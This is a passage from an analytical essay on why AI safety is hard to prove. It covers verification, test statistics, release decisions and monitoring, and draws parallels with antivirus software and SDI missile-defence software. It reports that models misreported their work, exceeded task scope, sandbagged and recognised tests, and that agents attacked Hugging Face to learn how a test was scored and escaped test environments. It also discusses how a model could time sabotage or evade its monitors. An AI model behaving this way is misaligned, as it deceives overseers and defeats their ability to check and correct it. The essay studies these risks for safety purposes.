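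Even software can be too complicated to model from outside. A developer may be able to prove that an AI agent's own code is secure. But to prove that the agent's messages will never trigger an undiscovered bug in another company's server, the developer would need a model of that server and of every other machine the agent might contact.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. They point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a perfect proof will still meet its specification over *n* steps with probability at least

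(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This is honest, but the guarantee shrinks with each decision, as in Yampolskiy's argument about compounding errors. If *ε* is one in a million and a controller makes ten decisions a second, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% in about 28 hours. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof does not show this.

People are hard to predict, so proponents also suggest that the model allow for everything a person might do, as in the press example. The method is much less useful for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any answer, and a verifier that had to allow for every possible reader would approve very little.

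I think one bolder reply proves less than it seems to. The argument is that an AI capable of overthrowing humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible if the danger is real.

A guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, because a single working plan would defeat it. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form that people could not inspect or use.

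Proponents of formal verification finally reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who would rather rely on testing, but it is less effective against supporters of a halt, who don't need to predict the behavior of an AI that is never built.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a more restricted design, which he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and it could serve as a guard that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. It would consider many theories *T* about the world, weight each by how well it fits the data *D*, and estimate the chance that an action *a* causes harm:

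P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*T* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *T*)

Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action causes harm is zero, 1% and 50% under each respectively. The weighted average is 0.59%. A guard with a limit of 0.1% would block the action, even though it is harmless under the most likely theory.

This is probabilistic safety, and the estimate can be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the exact calculation is usually intractable, so a neural network has to approximate the weights. They expect the approximation to approach the right answer with more training, but that gives no measure of its error at any given point. If the true theory is not among the candidates, more training will not add it. The guard also needs a definition of harm, although it could treat borderline cases as uncertain, whereas a proof would need a sharp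 line.

### What a rule of "verified systems only" would ban

The effect of requiring formal verification depends on what developers would have to prove. If the law didn't name a property, developers could comply without changing their systems, for example by proving that a language model with a cap on the length of its answers never exceeds the cap. If the law required proof that a model never causes serious harm, no large language model could legally run today.

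Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Developers would instead train a network, extract what it had learned and rewrite that as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that nothing need be lost in the conversion, since neural networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. That may be right, but converting a network that can discuss medicine is a huge step up from converting one that adds numbers, and nobody has done it. They also concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method would arrive too late.

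A gatekeeper would be less restrictive. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the AI remain an unreadable neural network, provided the verifier approves each output before it takes effect, much like Melo and colleagues' filter. A general AI could then legally design press controllers or write software libraries, with proofs attached. The rule would still ban most of what people now do with general AI, including chatting with the public, giving medical advice and browsing the web, because nobody can write the specifications for those tasks. "Formal Verification is Overrated" objects that companies limited to verified tools could not compete with those that used general AI, so the rule would need nearly as much international enforcement as an outright halt.

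In his talk, Tegmark proposes a milder rule that would make AGI illegal unless it comes with at least a quantitative limit on its risk, just as companies cannot sell drugs without one. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials. If regulators accepted similar statistics for AI, some general systems might pass, and the rule would no longer depend on formal verification.

For general AI, a strict rule would therefore work as a moratorium that ended for each system when its developer produced the proof. The moratorium would never end if nobody could write the specification. Unlike the British bill, it would give companies a reason to work on the problem, because a company that solved it could go ahead.

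The rule would also need an exemption for research. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use neural networks to discover the algorithms and proofs, so somebody must train and run powerful networks that have not been formally verified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the systems that write proofs only on mathematics and computer science, to limit what they learn about the outside world. Claude, today's best system for writing proofs, is a general model trained on far more than that. The exemption would therefore have to cover the kind of system that Yampolskiy fears could escape before release.

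## Releasing or withholding a model on test results instead of proof

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is harmless, so companies decide what to release by testing. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The reasons it gave for the two decisions were test results and safeguards, and none depended on whether safety is decidable.

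### How OpenAI decided

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was still the company's best model yet at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

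OpenAI has not said what test results it requires before releasing a model. Its *Deployment safety* site publishes system cards, which report safety test results, for models it has deployed, but GPT-6.1 Astra does not seem to have one. Outsiders know in which direction that model's results moved, but not how far or on how many tests.

This makes the November release hard to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is detailed, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is also a failure of honesty. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may have differed greatly in this respect, but without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell why its dishonesty was disqualifying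 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was not.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does set written thresholds, but they apply to dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level needs stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI released it with added safeguards. Under the framework, release depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. This adds a procedure to Leike's "good enough" standard but still sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

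Comparing each model with the last one is a sensible substitute for a numerical safety standard, since developers can measure a change more easily than an absolute level of safety. But it means treating the previous model as acceptable. If a company tolerated a 10% rise in misreporting with every release, the rate would more than double in eight releases. Mowshowitz thinks that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the models' work to become more demanding.

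### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

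because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A service that handled ten million tasks a day could still fail 10,000 times a day at that rate.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a larger test, a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved well in all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been about one in 18,000 tasks, or some 550 failures a day for the same service. But it misbehaved in some of them, and OpenAI reports that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

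A test of this size is good for such comparisons. If one model misbehaved in 1% of tasks and the next in 1.2%, running 54,000 tasks on each would usually reveal the difference. Testing therefore works best on faults that are common enough to count, like those Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, and is much worse at ruling out a rare catastrophe.

For a system that runs continuously, the same calculation uses hours instead of trials. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the test would take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

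Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As with Laplace's formula for safe years, if a program has run for *t* hours without failure, someone who started without a strong opinion should give it only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure.

AI companies have an enormous number of users, an advantage that aircraft makers lacked in 1993. A chatbot that 100 million people used for ten minutes a day would accumulate three billion hours of use in six months. But the public would be running the test, and the record would come too late to inform the decision to release. It would also soon be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a model's record applies to its successor only if somebody can show that the two behave alike. OpenAI found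 by testing GPT-6.1 Astra that it did not behave like its predecessor.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI suspended its internal use and concluded that tests need to match the length and variety of real work. Testers learn little about how an agent will behave on its third day of work from a thousand five-minute tasks without a failure. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected when told to do so.

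Test results are even weaker evidence when a model recognises tests, because Santos-Grueiro's theorem then applies and more trials don't help. OpenAI says this awareness limits what GPT-6 Astra's alignment results show, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it.

### How aviation and nuclear power get their numbers

The aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours came from accident records. Regulators started with about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems. They then shared that out among roughly 100 things that could go catastrophically wrong:

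10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

Engineers calculate a new aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its components, rather than flying it for three billion hours to check. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers know the components' failure rates from their long record in service. They make independence plausible by routing the pipes through different areas of the aircraft, so that one burst can't cut both.

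This reasoning fails for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Writing a second version from scratch helps less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Different students had written the versions separately, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

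Aviation regulators therefore control how people write software instead of relying on a failure rate for it. Developers of the most critical programs must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. A large language model has billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote to meet a requirement, so its developers have nothing comparable to trace.

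Nuclear regulators also set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and fewer than one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. Engineers estimate these figures by listing the events that could start an accident and multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails.

The record of past meltdowns is a reason for some caution about the results. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation. This rate isn't a fair measure of modern American plants, because it mixes countries and generations of reactor. But a single tsunami led to all three Fukushima meltdowns, and multiplying the probabilities of separate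 failures understates the risk when those failures can share a cause.

Even so, both industries understand how their machines work well enough to predict how they can fail, and AI developers do not. The two industries present their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on using safety cases for advanced AI, quotes an earlier definition of one as a "structured rationale" that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train any frontier model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Yet OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases only an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for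 aircraft or reactors because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Regulation modelled on aviation would face the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed government testing like that of the US aviation regulator. The paper mainly discusses an earlier OpenAI framework, and finds that measurement methods, defined thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments are mostly still missing. A regulator could write the one-in-a-billion figure into an AI law, but no company could show that it had met that standard.

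### Tegmark's request for a probability

In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a later account by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated risk had exceeded about three in a million.

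The physicists had a theory that let them compare the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and they found that the fire would go out. AI has no such theory, but Tegmark and three colleagues attempted a small part of one in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games and gave both sides chess-style ratings. They calculated that if the stronger side led by 400 points, a gap that makes the higher-rated chess player about a ten-to-one favorite, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the other games.

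These figures are alarming, but using them to estimate the risk of losing control of a real system requires assuming that real oversight resembles the games and that the weaker side has no other protection. Different companies might reasonably arrive at 0.1% and 50%, so it would be a mistake to treat the result like a reactor's failure rate. Tegmark's proposal is still worthwhile, because a company that published such a number would also have to publish its assumptions, which others could challenge.

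### Failures before release

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, but a model can cause harm before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

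The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents made the six-day attack. This discrepancy is worrying because estimating a failure rate requires counting the failures, and the early count was too low by a factor of several hundred.

The incident also shows how the assumption of independent trials can fail. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, which a tester could treat as a modest failure rate only if each agent were a separate trial. The agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. The chance that a particular agent misbehaves therefore depends on what the others are doing, and testing agents one at a time would miss this.

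Before the July case, a METR report with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped their test environments, and some tried to cover their tracks. The incidents show that such behaviour happens at several companies, but its rate is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks the agents performed in total.

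OpenAI responded with a small moratorium of its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. A threshold that applies only at release would not have required either pause. OpenAI did not say how much evidence it would need to lift the hold, so the condition was as vague as the bar for GPT-6.1 Astra.

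### Monitors that miss more

When tests can't rule out misbehaviour, developers try to catch it as it happens. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

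Monitoring could reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor misses 1% of attempts. If the misses are independent of the attempts, sabotage succeeds in one task out of a million. But a model that could tell when the monitor was weak, and waited until then, might succeed nearly every time it tried, raising the rate to close to one in 10,000. A misaligned model might make the two failures coincide on purpose, whereas Knight and Leveson's students did not intend their programs to fail together.

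The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported on December 2 that models are getting better at evading monitors. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

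OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading checks of its reasoning.

Most of these tests instruct the model to evade detection, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency to. OpenAI stresses that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. That is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from tests and monitors, which become less informative as models get better at evading detection. This trend is more serious than any single bad result for a company that bases its release decisions on tests.

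### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that AI companies' early policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment when a company could not manage the risks. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

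Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer study the most advanced models. It also said that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

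The argument from competition applies to companies the same objection that is made to a pause by the United States alone. It has some force, but it is also convenient, since every company in a race can say the same about the others. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a leading company can stop for two weeks and remain one, but not that it could do so after stopping for two years.

Anthropic's point about unclear tests could support the opposite policy. An unclear result lets a company continue if the rule is to stop only when tests show danger, but requires it to stop if the rule is to continue only when tests show safety. The choice of rule matters more as tests become harder to interpret. A company that drops its promise because the evidence is ambiguous has in effect chosen the first rule.

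The companies now want someone to coordinate them. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined calls in September to slow development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the limits or how developers would pass them. OpenAI has also said it will push for internationally compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

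### Whether incidents argue for a halt better than theorems do

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Rice's theorem is not evidence that the next model is dangerous, because the theorem holds whether or not the model is dangerous. It was true in 1953, when no computer could threaten humanity, and it would still be true if developers solved alignment next year.

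The July break-in is some evidence that developers' methods are inadequate for the next generation of models. Suppose someone thought in June that there was a 20% chance of this, and that such a break-in was four times as likely if the methods were inadequate. The break-in moves their odds from one to four to even, so their estimate rises to 50%. Learning Rice's theorem should not change their estimate unless they had been counting on a universal checker to solve the problem. The 20% and the factor of four are invented, and people will disagree about both, but with almost any reasonable choice the break-in would raise the estimate.

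Evidence of this kind can also support the case against a halt. GPT-6 Astra's lower number of flags is a reason for some optimism. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is another, and an opponent of a halt could fairly say that the process worked, since OpenAI's researchers found a problem and the company gave up a product because of it.

These facts support a moratorium with conditions, because the problems they reveal could get better. AISI did something similar on a small scale when it stopped its riskiest tests after its agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It named three changes it would make before resuming, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI made these changes and resumed most of its testing around the start of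 October.

A halt to frontier development would be much harder to end in this way, because its condition would have to concern the models themselves and not just the safeguards around them. That is why the declining effectiveness of monitoring is the best argument for stopping soon. OpenAI was able to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because tests revealed its faults. If models keep getting better at recognising tests and evading monitors, a later model with the same faults might pass.

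## Virus detection and missile defence as earlier disputes over unverifiable software

People argued about relying on unverifiable software long before anyone tested an AI agent. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can recognise every computer virus, yet people kept using computers and bought antivirus software. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could ever trust the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He had no theorem, but his argument was a stronger case against building something than Cohen's proof was. The United States never built the shield, though mostly for other reasons.

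### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He had the idea for his first experiment in November 1983, and the virus took eight hours to write. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that in five trials on a Unix computer, the attacker gained full control in under an hour every time, and once in under five minutes. The virus reached even users who knew about the attack.

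To show that no perfect detector exists, Cohen supposed that somebody had written one. Call it *D*, and let it return "virus" or "not a virus" for any program. He then described a program that consults *D* about itself and does the opposite:

```
ContradictoryVirus:
    if D(ContradictoryVirus) = "not a virus":
        infect another program
    otherwise:
        infect nothing
```

If *D* returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If *D* returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. *D* is wrong in both cases, whatever method it uses.

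The proof concerns copying, not harm, so even a perfect *D* would not have shown users which programs were harmful. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition if it can compile a new version of itself. Cohen also described a virus that would ask for permission and then compress each program it infected, saving over half the disk space.

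Cohen wrote that the only provably safe policy was "isolationism", under which users share no programs or data. This was the nearest equivalent to halting AI development, and he considered it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

The administrators of the Unix computer instead banned further security experiments, which also stopped a plan to add records that could have tracked viruses. Cohen complained that people often chose inadequate policies rather than trying to solve the technical problem. His complaint was justified in this case, because the ban hindered defenders and did nothing to deter attackers. Belrose later made a similar objection to an AI pause.

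### How antivirus software worked anyway

Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught. His example virus put the line "1234567" at the start of every file it infected, so a scanner could refuse to run files that began that way. The attacker could then change the line to "123456", and the scanner would need an update.

The antivirus industry did much the same on a huge scale. Companies collected samples of new viruses, found patterns that identified them and sent those patterns to customers. When virus writers altered their programs, the companies sent out more patterns. Some products also monitored programs as they ran and blocked any that suddenly began rewriting files.

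All these products made mistakes. Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that vendors trade false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. Suppose a scanner examines a million files, ten of them infected. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one clean file in 10,000, it raises about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. False alarms can also do damage. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook an essential Windows file for a virus, and many computers kept restarting until somebody repaired them.

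People tolerated these errors because they could usually recover by erasing an infected computer and restoring its files from a backup. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya wiped computers around the world, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. It managed this partly because one copy of the records that controlled access to its network survived in Ghana. A power cut there had taken the machine offline before the attack, accidentally providing the isolation Cohen described.

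Cohen also recognised that recovery has limits. If a virus waits long enough before doing damage, the backups contain it too. Updates protect most people only because somebody else is attacked first and can still send in a sample.

### Why Parnas resigned

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in space and on the ground. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

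Parnas was one of nine scientists whom the programme had asked for advice on computing, at $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defence research in general. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. In them Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave several reasons why nobody could trust the software:

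- Nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear attack.
- The war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to correct a mistake. Military software normally became reliable through repairs in the field, and in Vietnam programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers.
- Programmers had to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the battle.
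- The attack would destroy parts of the network that nobody could predict. Software copes well with broken equipment only when breakdowns are rare, independent and of a familiar kind.

He also explained why engineers cannot infer how software will behave between tested cases, as they can with a bridge. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in stress. Software lacks this regularity, and changing one digit can send a program down a path that nobody has tested.

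Parnas didn't expect formal verification to help. He wrote of a proof that the software was correct, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it." The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody had a trustworthy specification for the missile defence system.

In the essays, Parnas argued from experience of how people build software rather than from Turing or Rice, so some of his reasons could go out of date. The 500-line limit is now out of date, as the verification of seL4 and Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show. His point about specifications is still the main objection to proving that an AI system is harmless.

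### The replies to Parnas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In a letter of July 31, 1985, he wrote that the critics had "no basis in computer science" for predicting failure. A government study had estimated that the shield would need 6 to 10 million instructions. AT&T's telephone-switching software had 50 million lines, he wrote, and had worked well from the moment the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it in "battle". He thought simulated attacks and proofs about parts of the program could make SDI's software reliable too. In his draft notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he added that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs.

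McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled out this particular program, but Parnas had not claimed that one did. The telephone network was also a poor comparison. The Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research office, concluded in *SDI* (1988) that the long-distance system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. On January 15, 1990, AT&T's long-distance network broke down for about nine hours. Because of a fault in a recent software update, each switch that recovered from a problem sent out a message that could crash neighbouring switches running the same software. Engineers restored the service that night, but a missile shield that failed for nine hours would have been out of action for the entire war.

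The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a better reply in its *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985). The group agreed that such large software would inevitably contain errors, that nobody could test the whole shield short of a war, and even that the contractors' designs it had seen were not feasible. But it believed that a different design could work, in which small groups of satellites fought largely on their own. It found that close coordination, for instance to avoid shooting twice at one target, improved performance by only about 20% in some cases, so giving it up would sacrifice little.

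The looser design let engineers test a few parts and infer how the whole would perform. Military planners already did this with their own nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

This is a good argument, provided the parts fail independently. Suppose the shield has 100 satellites and each has an 80% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that fewer than 60 work is about one in a million. But if the 20% chance of failure comes from a possible fatal error in a program they all run, there is a 20% chance that none work. AT&T's switches were also separate machines, but they had the same fault.

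The Eastport group also expected less of the shield than Reagan did. The group wanted it to stop enough warheads that no Soviet planner could count on a successful attack, and a defence with some errors might do that. McCarthy noted that deterrence does not require perfection. Parnas judged the software against the goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete, and for that goal occasional failure would be a disaster. Much of the dispute was therefore about what the shield was for, a question computer scientists had no special authority to settle. Two of the group's members, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen (not the virus researcher), wrote in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that proposing national policy had not been their job.

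Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study, although the panel did not have to endorse its findings. The Office reached a conclusion closer to Parnas's view. It saw a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. SDI officials answered that they could test the system adequately, and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests.

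### What happened to the missile shield

The dispute over missile defence software was never settled. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), an audit for the Senate, reports that the United States had spent $30.4 billion on the programme by 1993, although Congress had provided an average of 29% less each year than the government requested. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved. President George H. W. Bush had redirected the programme towards stopping small attacks in 1991, and in May 1993 the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era".

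Supporters still defend the investment in SDI, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) credits it with preparing the technology for today's missile defences. Even if that is right, stopping a few missiles is much easier than the task Parnas considered impossible. His prediction about a massive attack remains untested because nobody has launched such an attack or built a shield against one.

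### Whether the proofs matter in practice

Some people in the AI debate are as impatient with impossibility proofs as McCarthy was with the critics of SDI. When Karl von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of Yampolskiy's controllability paper on LessWrong, a commenter replied, "I completely disagree that the arguments in this post prove anything about impossibility," and thought they were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics", meaning odd uses of words such as "control". CSER made a milder version of this complaint about the 2021 containment proof, saying that engineers do not have to analyse arbitrary programs.

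Such critics have good reason to be impatient with the LessWrong summary, which calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible" and infers that nobody can test for it automatically. But in Rice's theorem "non-trivial" only means that some programs have the property and others don't, so "prints the letter A" is as non-trivial as "never harms anyone".

The history of antivirus software also supports the critics up to a point. The one practical use of Cohen's theorem was to warn customers against any company that claimed to catch every virus without raising a false alarm. The theorem could not predict how well a real scanner would do, since it was consistent with a scanner that missed half of all viruses and with one that missed one in a million. Evans, who teaches the theorem, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and warns readers not to overstate the theorem's significance.

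A missing proof can still matter, though. Parnas showed without a theorem that the lack of any good evidence for the shield's reliability was a serious problem. The LessWrong commenter did not deny this, and agreed that controlling a superintelligence presents severe problems.

The objection that the containment proof would justify banning phones also applies to the other theorems, which would equally justify banning spreadsheets and virus scanners themselves. Supporters of a halt reply that ordinary software cannot cause extinction. This is nearly true, although in September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and a nuclear war might have followed if the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had not judged it a false alarm. The difference in possible harm is a good reason to demand more evidence about a superintelligence than about a spreadsheet. But supporters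 who rely on it concede the objection, because their case then rests on the possible harm and not on the theorems.

### When a missing proof matters

A missing proof matters most when people could not recover from a failure, when an adversary is trying to cause one, and when nobody can run a realistic test. Some of the systems in these disputes had only one or two of these problems:

| Software | Can people recover from a failure? | Is there an adversary? | Is a realistic test possible? |
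|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scanner | Usually | Yes, virus writers | Yes, in daily use |
| Telephone network | Yes, within hours | Rarely | Yes, in daily use |
| Space shuttle | Not if the crew dies | No | Only in part |
| SDI shield | No | Yes, the Soviet Union | No |

The shuttle shows that software can work the first time it is used. Its first flight into orbit, in 1981, carried two astronauts, and the Eastport group noted in 1985 that the critical software for ascent and descent had never failed in flight. But that software had to handle gravity and air resistance, not an enemy who could adapt to defeat it. Antivirus companies do face such enemies, but their customers can restore lost files. SDI's software would have had to work the first time against an enemy, with no way to undo the damage if it failed.

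Most of what people do with AI today resembles the telephone network more than the shield. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer or an agent breaks some code, people can usually correct the mistake, and companies can observe millions of ordinary tasks. The telephone network becomes a worse comparison as AI systems become more capable. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it really could take control of the world, just as nobody could safely test the shield with a real nuclear attack. Testing the parts, as Eastport proposed, would work only if the parts failed independently, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned.

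Another difference is that a misaligned AI would be both the system under test and the adversary. The SDI software had no goals of its own, and its adversary was the Soviet Union.

Cohen's proof is more relevant to AI than the critics allow. His contradictory virus is an artificial program, but virus writers do something similar by hand when they test a new virus against commercial scanners and keep changing it until none of them detects it. An AI agent that could run the monitor watching it could do the same. The theorem doesn't show that the agent would evade a good monitor, but the risk gives developers a reason to deny agents access to their monitors. Cohen suggested a similar precaution in 1987, which was to keep changing the detection threshold so that attackers couldn't easily work it out.

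Developers can also limit the damage from failures without proving that their software is safe. Cohen recommended dividing users into separate groups so that an infection in one could not spread to the others. His early measurements suggested that a few users did most of the sharing, so protecting only those users would greatly slow a virus. AI companies could similarly isolate groups of agents from one another and store backups where no agent can reach them.

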